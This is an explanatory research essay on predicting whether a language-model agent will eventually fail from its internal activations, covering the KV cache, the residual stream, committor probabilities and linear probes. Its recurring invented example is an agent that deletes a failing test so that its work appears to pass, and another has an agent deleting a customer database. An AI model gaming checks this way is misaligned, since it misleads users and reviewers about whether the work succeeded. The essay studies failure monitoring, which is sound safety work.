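# Model activations as the state for predicting whether a language-model agent will eventually fail

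## Agent runs, activations and the probability of eventual failure

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It outputs requests for actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and continues from the results. A run can go wrong well before it ends. For example, the agent might misread a file at step 12, base its later work on the error, and submit a broken result at step 90. To detect such failures early, researchers have begun to train small classifiers that predict eventual failure from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. How accurate these predictions can be depends on what the activations at a given step contain, since they might leave out a fact that decides the outcome.

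### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program called the harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model receives the prompt as tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and produces new tokens one at a time. These form either a closing message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of such calls.

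An agent run is the whole sequence from the first prompt to a final outcome. The context is the sequence of tokens the model can read at a given moment of the run. The environment is everything outside the model that affects the outcome, including files, servers, people, and tests the agent never sees.

A closing message ends the loop but does not determine whether the run succeeded. Bolin points out that the main output of a coding agent is often the code it leaves on the user's machine, and a reviewer or a hidden test suite may check that code later. The context can also be shorter than the history of the run. Every model has a maximum number of tokens per query, so when a conversation grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a smaller list of items that represents what has happened so far. After this step, called compaction, the text of an early action may be gone even though its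 effects on the files remain.

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the software samples one of them, so two runs that start from the same context can end differently. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) attributes part of agent failure to this randomness, which can push an agent off the productive path in a task it is able to do. The paper reports that each step off the path raises by 22.7 percentage points the probability that the next step is off it too. This figure measures how deviations persist, not directly how many of them end in failure. Their persistence is a reason to describe a run's prospects with a probability that changes from step to step.

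There is also some evidence that agents begin to fail before their actions show it. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) followed agents step by step through three controlled environments (puzzles, graph navigation and chains of tool calls) and found that the world state they maintained generally failed before they took their first invalid action. The order could differ in less controlled tasks.

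### What the model computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, for each token in the context. The vector starts as a table entry for that token and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the most recent token into probabilities for the next token.

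Attention moves information between tokens. In every attention layer, each token produces three smaller vectors, called the query, key and value. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the values, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. The vector at token 50,000 can therefore carry information from token 300. Later tokens never change the keys and values of earlier ones, so serving software stores these in a key-value cache (KV cache) instead of recomputing them.

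The KV cache is much larger than the last-token activation (the residual-stream vector at the most recent token, usually at one chosen layer). For example, a model might have 32 layers, 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, and 2,048 key and value numbers stored per token per layer. At 100,000 tokens of context, its KV cache holds about 6.5 billion numbers, while its last-token activation at one layer holds 4,096.

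A probe compresses further. To build one, a researcher saves an activation vector h from each of many runs, labels it with the outcome (1 for failure, 0 for success), and fits a small classifier while the model itself stays as it was. The commonest kind is logistic regression, which outputs

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where the weights w and the offset b are all that the researcher trains. Whatever the vector contained, a single number comes out.

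The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. For example, if a probe gives two failed runs 0.8 and 0.4, and two successful runs 0.6 and 0.3, it orders three of the four failed-successful pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the outputs, so halving them all leaves it unchanged. A probe can therefore have an excellent AUROC even if its outputs are badly wrong as probabilities.

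### The committor

Chemists and physicists have long worked with the kind of probability that a failure forecast is after. A molecule wanders between two stable shapes, and they ask which one it will reach first from where it is now. The answer is the committor, or splitting probability, an idea that *Splitting probabilities as a test of reaction coordinate choice in single-molecule experiments* (2011) traces back to the chemist Lars Onsager. Lucente, Rolland and colleagues (2021), in *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions*, define it as the probability that a process starting at x hits one set of states before another. For an agent run the two sets are failure and success:

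q(x) = P(the run reaches failure before success, given that it is now at x).

Someone has to define which states count as failure and which count as success. If failure means taking a harmful action and success means completing the task, an agent that deletes a customer database at step 30 and completes its task at step 50 reaches failure before success.

The committor obeys a simple equation when the process is a Markov chain, which means that the probabilities of the next state depend on the present state and on nothing earlier. Lindner and Hellmann (2018), in *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions*, write this condition as P(next state | present and all past states) = P(next state | present state). For such a chain Helfmann, Ribera Borrell and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Transition Path Theory*, give the system that q solves. Written for agent runs, it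 is:

- q(x) = 1 if x is a failure;
- q(x) = 0 if x is a success;
- q(x) = Σ P(x→y) q(y) otherwise, where the sum runs over all possible next states y.

The last line holds because a run that fails from x must first move to some next state and then fail from there.

A toy agent makes this concrete. It is either still searching for a bug or has found it. From searching, each step leaves it searching with probability 0.5, takes it to the bug with probability 0.25, and ends in a wrong submission with probability 0.25. Once it has found the bug, each step produces a correct fix with probability 0.6 and otherwise sends it back to searching. The equations are

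q(searching) = 0.5 q(searching) + 0.25 q(found) + 0.25

q(found) = 0.4 q(searching)

and their solution is q(searching) = 0.625 and q(found) = 0.25.

This toy agent has unlimited time, and real ones do not. Harnesses cap the number of steps, and under a cap the same situation becomes more or less hopeful depending on how many steps remain. Helfmann and colleagues handle the finite case by giving q a time index: the value now is the average of the values one step later, worked backwards from the deadline. In their version a process that is still between the two sets at the deadline counts as not having reached the target. With failure as the target, a run that times out would then count as a non-failure, which is rarely what an evaluator wants. To score unfinished work as failed work, one has to put expired runs into the failure set. For the toy agent the choice matters a great deal near the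 end:

| Steps left | q(searching) if running out of steps is a failure | q(searching) if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.850 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.463 |
| No limit | 0.625 | 0.625 |

A deadline can also change which route is worth taking. In an example from Helfmann and colleagues, a particle can cross from one valley to another directly, over a high barrier, or through a third valley, where the barriers are lower but the particle gets stuck for a long time. With unlimited time, most crossings go through the third valley, but in a short window most go directly. Similarly, a slow rewrite that would work with fifty steps left is no use to an agent with only ten, so x should include the number of steps remaining. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) makes the same assumption for finite decision problems with fully observed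 states, by including the time step in the state.

A logistic probe trained on run outcomes estimates the committor q, as far as the activations and the probe's simple form allow. *Autonomous artificial intelligence discovers mechanisms of molecular self-organization in virtual experiments* (2021) learned committors for molecular systems in the same way. It started trajectories from a configuration, recorded which end state each one reached, and treated each outcome as a coin flip whose bias is the committor. It then trained a neural network, with its output passed through the S-shaped sigmoid function used in logistic regression, to find the bias that made the recorded outcomes most likely. The failure probe uses activations in place of atomic positions.

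### Why the latest message is not a state

In an invented example, two coding runs have the same latest message, "tests pass, submitting". In one, the agent fixed the bug, and the probability of failure is 0.1. In the other, the probability is 0.9 because the agent deleted a failing test 40 steps earlier, and the hidden test suite that will grade the work still contains that test. If both kinds of run are equally common, the best estimate from the latest message alone is 0.5, which is off by 0.4 for every run.

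Not knowing whether a test was deleted worsens a forecaster's standard scores. A forecaster who knows q exactly reaches an AUROC of 0.90 on these runs, not 1, because some runs with a deleted test succeed anyway and some honest fixes fail. A forecaster who sees only the latest message gets 0.5. The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lucente and colleagues show that its expected value for a forecast p is q(1−q) + (p−q)². Here q(1−q) is 0.09, which no forecaster can avoid, and not knowing about the deletion adds 0.16.

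*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) studies a closely related problem, which it calls state aliasing, in world models that predict the next screen of a graphical interface from the current screen and an action. The benchmark consists of 800 pairs of histories from real Android applications. In each pair, the current screen and next action match, but something off-screen, such as the contents of the clipboard, differs and changes the correct outcome. A predictor that sees only the screen and action must give the same answer for both histories, and the paper proves that this carries a minimum penalty regardless of the predictor's design. Applying the formula for that minimum to the two coding runs gives about 0.53 bits per forecast, compared with one bit for predicting a fair coin flip with no information.

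In the paper's experiments, giving the world models the complete interaction history restored only part of their performance, while giving them the relevant hidden state directly restored most of it. The complete history contains everything that could be learned from past interaction, so the remaining errors came from the models' failure to use that information. Some of the recovery with the hidden state may also come from presentation, since the interface that supplied it spelled out what it implied for the current action. The paper therefore divides a predictor's excess error into error from information missing from its input and error from information it had but did not use. Either could explain a weak failure probe, so a poor score alone cannot establish that the activations lack the information.

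In the coding example, the missing fact is still in the context unless compaction has removed it. It is less clear whether the last-token activation contains it too. That activation can draw on the whole context through attention, so identical final messages can produce different activations, but it may not encode the deletion.

### Two demands on a summary

Let z be any summary of the context, such as a message, a vector or the output of a probe. z is sufficient for failure if q(context) is a function of z, so that any two contexts with the same z have the same failure probability. *Splitting probabilities as a test of reaction coordinate choice in single-molecule experiments* describes the approximate version that chemists look for, in which configurations that share a value of a good coordinate have closely grouped committor values. The latest message falls far short of even this approximate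 standard, because contexts that share it can have failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9.

The whole context is trivially a sufficient state. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) notes that in sequential decision problems generally, the full history is already a state, compressing it is optional, and a smaller state need not be unique or minimal. Several different sets of activations in a transformer could therefore each be sufficient, so it would be a mistake to search for the one place that holds the state of the run.

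A Markov state must also determine the probabilities of the whole future, and it must be possible to update it from its current value and the next input alone. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) defines a closely related notion from control theory, the information state. Given the next action, an information state must determine the expected reward of the current step and the probabilities of its own next value, and a fixed rule must produce that next value from the old one, the action and the new observation. If the reward is 1 at the step where a run enters failure and 0 at every other step, the expected total reward is q, so an information state for this reward is sufficient for predicting failure.

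If the summary also predicts the next observation, and the agent chooses its actions from the summary alone, the update rule can be applied repeatedly to predict the whole future one step at a time. Sinha and Mahajan give a fixed window of recent observations and actions as a simple example of a summary that need not meet these conditions. A 20-step window leaves out the deleted test, and a 50-step window includes it but still leaves out anything that happened more than 50 steps back.

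A summary can predict its own next value without being informative. Ni and colleagues note that a constant does so perfectly. They show that a summary that determines the immediate reward and its own next value also determines the total future reward, but that the converse can fail. Their theorem concerns the best achievable reward, whereas the agent here follows a fixed model. The converse also fails here, and q is the simplest example.

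The probability q summarizes a run in one number that is, by construction, sufficient for predicting eventual failure. By the committor equation, the expected value of q one step later equals q now, but q does not determine the spread around that average. If two runs both have q = 0.5, one may be about to execute a decisive test, after which q will be close to 0 or 1, while the other has thirty steps of slow work ahead and its q will barely change at the next one. The current q and a new observation are also not enough to determine the updated q. Suppose the agent in each run now reads that the integration tests pass. If the only uncertainty in the first run was whether those tests would pass, its q drops to almost 0, while q in the second run stays near 0.5 if the uncertainty there concerns a security requirement that the tests do not cover.

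*Exact dynamical coarse-graining without time-scale separation* (Lu and Vanden-Eijnden, 2014) addresses the same difficulty for particles that diffuse in an energy landscape. It follows a coordinate that is a linear rescaling of the committor. The coordinate has no drift, but the size of its random jumps depends on the particle's full position. Averaging over the positions that share a coordinate value produces a self-contained one-dimensional equation, which gives exact average travel times between regions. The equation does not reproduce the exact motion or, in general, the variability of the travel times.

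Even this partial success depends on equilibrium, where every movement is as frequent as its reverse. *Nonequilibrium Optimal Reaction Coordinates for Diffusion* (2023) identifies the committor as the optimal single coordinate for reactions at equilibrium, and requires a second committor, for the time-reversed process, when the system is out of equilibrium. Agent runs are not at equilibrium, because agents submit work at the end and never reverse the submission.

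Ni and colleagues point out that transformer encoders do not satisfy the update requirement, unlike recurrent networks, which compute each new summary from the old one and the latest input. A transformer's last-token activation at step 61 cannot be computed from only the last-token activation at step 60 and the new token, because attention also uses the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens. The KV cache, which holds those keys and values, is a more promising candidate for the state.

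So far q has been a function of the context alone, although the outcome also depends on the environment. Let e stand for the environment's actual condition. Then

q(context) = Σ P(e | context) q(context, e),

an average over all the conditions that the context leaves open. A summary can match q(context) exactly and still be far from q(context, e) in a particular run, for example when a server has gone down and no tool output has yet shown it. The average also depends on which environments an evaluator draws from, so the same context can have a different q on a different set of tasks. Compaction can turn one kind of gap into the other: if it removes the record of the deleted test, the deletion survives only as a fact about the files, and even a perfect summary of the context may then miss it.

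Activations therefore have to be judged relative to either the context alone or the context together with the environment. In each case, one can ask whether the KV cache, the last-token activation and the output of a probe are each sufficient for predicting failure, and whether each is a Markov state.

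## Whether the key-value cache determines what the model will do next

Of the three candidates, the KV cache keeps the most. The case for treating it as the model's state rests on three premises:

- The model's weights stay fixed during a run.
- The cache and the incoming token determine the probabilities of the token that follows.
- The cache and the incoming token also determine the updated cache.

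If all three hold, anyone who has the cache needs nothing else from the past to work out how the model will respond to any future sequence of tokens.

The weights are fixed by assumption. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, proves the other two premises for a standard transformer. The proof starts from the causal mask, which keeps a token from attending to later ones by setting their match scores to minus infinity, so their attention weights are zero. Everything else in a layer treats each token separately. Adding a token therefore leaves the earlier tokens' vectors unchanged at the first layer and, by induction, at every later one, so the cached keys and values are the same as those a fresh pass over the longer text would produce. The new token's vector at each layer depends only on its vector from the layer below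 and the cached keys and values.

In state-space form, with X_n for the cache after n tokens, w for the incoming token and z for the scores of all possible next tokens, the result is:

X_{n+1} = φ(X_n, w)

z_{n+1} = η(X_n, w)

The function φ appends the new token's keys and values to the cache, and η runs the token through the layers and reads off the scores. The vector that leaves the last layer never enters the cache, so X_n does not directly contain the scores for token n+1. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the state as the cache plus the final-layer vector at the latest token. Saving the cache and a token the model has not yet processed works equally well.

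While the model is writing, the incoming tokens are its own samples, so the cache and pending token together form a Markov chain. When an agent calls a tool, the next tokens come from outside the model. The cache determines how the model will respond to each possible tool output but not which output will arrive, so it is a Markov state of the model given the incoming tokens, but not of the whole agent run.

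Showing that the cache is sufficient for predicting failure takes one more step, because q(context) also depends on what the context implies about the environment. If two contexts produced the same cache, the model would respond to them identically, but the test file might be missing in one run and present in the other. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (Magarshak, 2026) argues that two contexts never produce the same cache. A first-layer key is the token's table entry multiplied by a fixed matrix, so two tokens share a key only if the matrix maps the difference between their entries to zero. This has probability zero for randomly drawn weights. Trained weights are not drawn at random, so for a real model it is a plausible assumption that no two tokens share a key. If that assumption holds, one can recover each token from the cache, so q(context) is a function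 of the cache.

### Whether the residual stream can replace the cache

*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims that the residual stream is a smaller exact state, which would be easier to study, and that the cache is "entirely redundant". To compute keys and values, each layer normalizes a token's residual vector, multiplies it by fixed matrices and, for keys, rotates the result by an amount that depends on the token's position. These steps are deterministic, so anyone who has the vector entering a layer can recompute that layer's keys and values. In tests on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, the recomputed keys and values exactly equalled the stored ones in every layer with full attention. Each model also produced the same 30 tokens with and without a cache under greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token.

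In a further experiment, Qasim and colleagues ran a model on "What language is spoken in France?" and replaced its residual stream at one layer with the one from "What is the capital of Australia?". The model answered "Canberra". The KL divergence between its output distribution and that of the Australian prompt, a measure of how far apart they are, was zero. This held at all 30 layers of one model and all 24 of another. The researchers conclude that the residual stream is a complete Markov state at every depth.

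That conclusion goes further than the experiment, which measured only the next token. Suppose the swap happens at layer 20 of 30. Every position at that layer now holds a vector from the Australian prompt, so the model computes "Canberra" in the remaining layers exactly as it would for that prompt, and the divergence must be zero. To produce the token after "Canberra", the model starts again from the first layer. Below layer 20, it attends to keys and values computed from the French prompt. The swap cannot replace these because computation runs only from lower layers to higher ones.

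The vectors at layer ℓ, taken at all positions, determine the next-token distribution, but computing the distributions for later tokens also requires keys and values from the layers below ℓ. Only layer 0 has no layers below it, and its vectors are just the tokens' embeddings. By this argument, the only layer that is enough to compute all the later distributions is in effect the text itself. One might be able to identify the tokens from the layer-20 vectors and run the model again from the start, but that also means recomputing from the text.

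The paper's memory figures have the same problem. On Gemma 3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers, the cache takes 136 KB per token and a single residual vector takes 5 KB. The 27-fold saving requires one vector to serve all 34 layers. But the paper's algorithm stores a residual vector for each layer and recomputes that layer's keys and values from it, which takes 34 × 5 = 170 KB per token, more than the cache. By the same arithmetic, storing one vector per layer takes more memory than the cache in every one of the six models except Qwen3-0.6B. If the single vector comes from layer 0 instead, recovering the upper layers' keys and values takes a full forward pass, and a token ID of a few bytes would work just as well.

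*RISK-KV* (2026) omits the keys and values of some layers and approximates them from other layers. It predicts each omitted layer's input with a separately fitted regression, then applies the model's original matrices to that prediction. The paper uses the full exact cache as the baseline.

### Why an exact state helps so little

Magarshak states as a lemma that, with fixed weights and a deterministic forward pass, the same text always gives the same keys and values, so the cache contains no information beyond the text. A forecaster of unlimited skill would therefore predict failure equally well from the transcript or the cache. Calling the cache sufficient for predicting failure adds nothing to the observation that the full context is sufficient.

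In a small Markov chain, such as the toy bug-fixing agent, an evaluator can estimate q for each state by counting how many of the runs that visited it went on to fail. This does not work for caches, because two runs share a cache only if their entire token histories match. Magarshak puts the uncertainty of fluent English at roughly 3.3 to 4.3 bits per token for a typical model. Agent transcripts may be much more predictable, but even at 0.3 bits per token, a typical passage of 100 tokens has a probability of 2^−30, about one in a billion. Runs on the same task soon diverge, and after that each cache appears in the logs only once, so its observed failure rate is 0 or 1, whatever q was. To estimate an intermediate value, the evaluator has to sample fresh continuations from a saved point.

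Limiting the context length does not make counting feasible either. Pakniyat shows that if a model keeps only its most recent tokens, up to some maximum, text generation is a Markov chain with finitely many states. GPT-2-small, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum context of 1,024 tokens, has about 10^4,814 states.

The chain also does not define which texts count as failures. Pakniyat adds an external evaluator to classify them and assumes a minimum error rate, since the architecture does not imply one. If each claim has at least probability α of being wrong given that all earlier claims were correct, the probability that all M claims are correct is at most (1−α)^M. With α = 0.01 and M = 100, this bound is about 0.37. It does not limit the probability that an agent eventually succeeds, because the agent can correct an earlier mistake.

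### Whether the cache is minimal

Pakniyat also describes the cache as a "minimal sufficient statistic" of past inputs. The accompanying proof covers the update and the scores but not minimality. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic, so a minimal one must take the same value for any two histories with the same distribution over futures.

The cache fails this test in a transformer where the matrices that carry attention's output into the residual stream are all zero. Pakniyat's proof still applies, since it does not depend on the values of the weights. Attention has no effect in this model, so the next-token probabilities depend only on the latest token and its position. The histories "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" therefore have identical futures, but their caches differ because "cat" and "dog" have different first-layer keys. The latest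 token and its position are a sufficient state for this model and are far smaller than the cache.

Exactly equal futures are probably rare in trained models, because a later question can always refer to the past. Suppose two coding agents read the same two files in opposite orders and find nothing wrong. They may well continue in the same way unless a user asks which file they opened first. The cache records the order, but the order usually does not matter for predicting failure, and q may be almost the same in both runs.

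Oomerjee and colleagues give a reason to expect trained models to keep this kind of surplus information. The cache after token 500 contains every earlier cache, so it still holds the information used for the 499 predictions the model has already made. The paper derives a bound showing that, to fit the training text better, a model must keep more information about its input in the cache, whether or not that information helps with later reasoning steps. The paper then adds a small second transformer that rewrites parts of the cache after each reasoning step. This raised scores on some mathematics benchmarks by up to 6.6 percentage points. The gains are consistent with the idea that the surplus interferes with reasoning, although the second transformer also adds trained parameters and computation.

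### What else the state has to include

The sampler converts the scores z into probabilities by dividing them by a temperature τ and applying a softmax, so the same cache leads to different behaviour under different settings. Suppose two tokens are plausible, the right one scores 2 points higher, and the wrong one leads to failure. The probability of the wrong token is 0.12 at τ = 1, 0.27 at τ = 2 and 0.02 at τ = 0.5. Thus q differs across the three cases even though the activations up to that point are identical. The state must therefore include the temperature and any other sampling rule, or the forecaster must hold them fixed.

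Rounding can also change the model's output, because computers store activations with limited precision and the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared generation with and without a cache on three models, using 16-bit numbers and school mathematics problems. The text differed in every case, even with greedy decoding. With 32-bit numbers, no token changed. Qasim and colleagues found no differences, but they used another 16-bit format and report a run of 30 tokens per model, while Chodavarapu and Xu generated up to 128 tokens per problem. A rounding difference changes the chosen token only when the top candidates are nearly tied, and longer outputs contain more near-ties.

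A cache rebuilt from the transcript can therefore differ slightly from the one the model used, and the continuation depends on the cache the model used. Chodavarapu and Xu could not restore the cache-free output by patching the residual stream, even when they patched all layers at once. This is expected if the differences lie in the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. They found higher accuracy with the cache in eight of nine conditions. If this holds up, rounding can also shift the probability of failure, although they present the difference as a sign of systematic bias and not as a measure of reasoning ability.

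Serving software often shrinks the cache to save memory, for instance by evicting entries that seem unimportant. Qasim and colleagues tested five eviction methods on two small models with contexts of 512 tokens. Even when the methods kept 384 tokens, at most 28% of the generated tokens matched those from the full cache. This figure exaggerates the loss, since one early difference can change every token after it. Other software stores the entries with fewer bits, which can raise the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between. *CarrierKV* (2026) reports that 4-bit keys raised the perplexity of Qwen3-4B by 0.80 in the first 4,000 tokens of a 32,000-token window and by 1.07 in the last 4,000, so long agent runs may suffer more than short ones.

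A reduced cache can still be a state of the modified system, but not of the original model. If the eviction rule ranks tokens by the attention they have received so far, the state also includes the running attention totals. Eviction can remove the entries for a command that deleted a test. The transcript may then be the better basis for a forecast, because it still contains that command.

Some models drop old cache entries by design. In 29 of Gemma 3-4B's 34 layers, each token attends only to a window of recent tokens. Older entries in those layers cannot affect later tokens, so discarding them loses nothing. However, the state has to match the window and the positions within it. When Qasim and colleagues recomputed the keys and values without these constraints, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test with four answer options, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, the level of guessing.

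The cache can also hold information that the transcript lacks. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) describes a system that reuses a document's keys and values after the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) has changed, so the reused entries still reflect the old instructions. With GPT-OSS-120B, average performance on 25 long-context tasks was comparable to that with full recomputation, though the simplest form of reuse had substantial limitations on questions that required reasoning across documents. The current transcript doesn't determine the cache in such a system, so a forecaster needs the cache itself or a record of how the software assembled it.

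In hybrid models, the KV cache covers only some of the layers. Qwen lists 40 layers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in ten groups of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. The model card for a compressed version, *Qwen3.6 35B-A3B MoE*, describes Gated DeltaNet as a form of attention with a fixed-size recurrent state. The exact state therefore consists of the keys and values from ten layers and the recurrent states of the other thirty. A researcher who saves only the KV cache cannot resume a run of this model without reprocessing the text.

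### Whether the cache makes failure easier to predict

Activations computed from the text cannot contain more information than the text, but they can make some of it easier to extract. A logistic regression on raw token numbers would hardly detect that an agent deleted a failing test, whereas the model's processing may have encoded the deletion in a form that a simple classifier can use. This is a good reason to train predictors on activations. The case for using the cache then depends on how well actual classifiers perform, and the exactness of the cache no longer supports it.

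In *Beyond Speedup*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well cache contents indicate whether a model's answer is correct. They averaged the value vectors over layers to get one vector per token, then measured how far and at what angle this vector moved from each token to the next. Their score is the average movement over an answer, which requires no trained classifier. They compared it with an earlier method that tracks residual-stream vectors from layer to layer. The table gives the better of two variants for each method and a baseline based on the model's token probabilities.

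| Model and test | AUROC, cache | AUROC, residual stream | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TheoremQA | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2-7B, MATH | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2-7B, TheoremQA | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.05 |

The cache outperforms the residual stream in three of the four comparisons, but these results should be read with caution. Xing and colleagues took the residual-stream figures from the earlier paper, and those for Llama come from an older version of the model. The token-probability baseline for Qwen2-7B also has a strangely low AUROC of 0.05 on TheoremQA, which is as informative as 0.95 because the ranking can be reversed. With its ranking reversed, the baseline would beat the cache on both TheoremQA and MATH, where it would score 0.88. Something in these data makes right and wrong answers very easy to separate,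 and the high scores for the cache are weak evidence until someone explains what it is.

Xing and colleagues also used cache features to decide whether a question needs long reasoning. They report up to 5.7 times fewer generated tokens with little loss of accuracy. Both applications concern single questions, and neither shows that the cache can predict failure partway through an agent run.

A simple classifier needs an input of fixed size, but the cache grows with every token, so it has to be condensed first. Xing and colleagues averaged keys and values over all tokens, attention heads and layers. On four text-classification tasks, the resulting vectors scored between 0.35 and 0.63, compared with 0.71 to 0.95 for a model built to produce such vectors. The proof that the cache is an exact state does not apply to an average of its entries. In a run of 100,000 tokens, the few that record a deleted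 test barely change the average. The model itself condenses the cache more selectively, by attending to it from the latest token.

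## What the last token's activations keep and lose of the earlier context

At the latest token, the model attends to the cache and adds the result to that token's residual stream. Most probes read this last-token activation, usually at a single layer, because it has the same size at every step and the model computes it anyway. The model also predicts the next token from it, so by the last layer it must contain whatever the model has gathered from the context for that prediction.

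None of this shows that the last token's activations are the best input for predicting failure. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, a study of question-answering agents, Mehta and Datta (2026) used the last token of each step because earlier work on single answers had done so. They call this a convention and leave open whether another choice would work better. Whether the activation vector can replace the context depends on whether it contains the facts that affect q and whether a simple probe can extract them.

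### Present and usable information

Ordinary information theory measures only whether the facts are there. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an opponent's encrypted messages. They have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, even though nobody without the key can read the plans from them. The paper therefore measures information relative to a set V of predictors that someone is able to use. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average log loss, in bits, that a predictor in V can reach on an outcome Y without any input, and let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest it can reach with X as input. The usable information, or V-information, is

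I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

This is the ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible function, and the information a linear probe can extract from X when V contains only logistic regressions.

Activations can fully determine whether a run fails even when a linear probe can't use them to predict it. Suppose a coding agent may rename a function that appears in two files, and the code breaks if it renames the function in only one of them. Let a = 1 if the agent renamed the function in the first file and b = 1 if it did so in the second, and let each be 0 otherwise, with all four combinations equally common. The run fails exactly when a and b differ, so a vector with a and b as two of its entries has 1 bit of mutual information with the outcome. But no weighted sum of a and b separates the failures from the successes. The best logistic regression outputs 0.5 for every run,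 and the usable information is 0 bits. If the model also stores the product ab as a third entry, then a + b − 2ab is 1 for every failure and 0 for every success, and a linear probe can get the full bit.

The product ab contains no information beyond what is in a and b, but it makes that information usable. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about computed features in general.

### Whether different contexts always give different vectors

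Under idealized assumptions, the last-token activation loses no information about the earlier context. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) treats a transformer's computations as exact operations on real numbers. It considers the squared distance between the last-token vectors of two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. Because the components of a standard transformer are real-analytic (a power series describes them around every point), so is this distance. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so small that randomly drawn weights have probability zero of falling in it.

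Some weights separate the two prompts, for example by making the last token attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ. The distance is therefore not zero for all weights, so random initial weights give any two prompts different vectors with probability one. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that gradient descent cannot move the weights into the thin set where the distance is zero.

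If each context has its own vector, q(context) is a function of the vector, so the last-token activation is sufficient for predicting failure. It would also be a Markov state, because someone with unlimited resources could recover the whole context from the current vector, append the next token and run the model again to get the next vector. The model itself needs the old keys and values to compute that next vector.

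No practical method can recover the prompt from the last token's vector alone. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm needs the vectors at every position. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first vector, then does the same for each later token. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds on average. Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a ten-token prompt would take at most 1.3 million trials. With only the last vector, the algorithm couldn't check the first nine tokens one by one, and a plain search would have to cover about 10^51 prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work.

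They conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. This is right in exact arithmetic, but it does not help someone build a probe. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical standard, counting a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse function. The theorem also does not establish how far apart the vectors are. Among 100,000 prompts, the two closest vectors in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 apart. If the vectors for two contexts with failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 are that close, a linear probe with weights of ordinary size gives both contexts almost the same forecast.

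### What a linear probe can read

It would be more useful if the model arranged the relevant information in a simple way. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found this in small transformers, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They generated training data with hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each hidden state. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

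One of their example processes emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees a 1 should assign probability 2/3 to the random bit coming next and 1/3 to a 0. If the next token is another 1, it must be the random bit, so a 0 follows. In general, the new belief state after token x is η T^(x), rescaled to sum to one, where η is the row vector of current state probabilities and entry (i, j) of T^(x) is the probability of emitting x and moving to state j from state i.

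Belief states matter for failure prediction because the probability of failure, q, is linear in them. If a run fails with probability q(s) when the hidden state is s, and the belief state assigns probability η(s) to s, then q(context) = Σ η(s) q(s). If a model stores its belief state linearly, a linear probe can recover the exact probability of any outcome that depends on the context only through the hidden state.

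Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on data from a machine with three hidden states, then fitted a linear regression from the transformer's 64-dimensional final residual stream to the correct belief states. These belief states form a fractal, and the regression reproduced it, even on inputs left out of the fit. The fractal disappeared when the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

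Another machine emits two random bits and then their exclusive or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. After the first bit, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever that bit was. But the first bit still affects the token after that, so the two cases have different belief states and the same next-token prediction. For this machine, the regression did not succeed on any layer alone, only when the researchers joined the vectors from all layers. Distances between the joined vectors tracked distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). A probe on one layer can therefore miss distinctions that the model keeps, particularly those that do not affect the next token.

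These machines had at most five hidden states and three different tokens. Shai and colleagues expect the belief states for natural language to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a real model could store them only in compressed form. It is unknown what that compression would discard.

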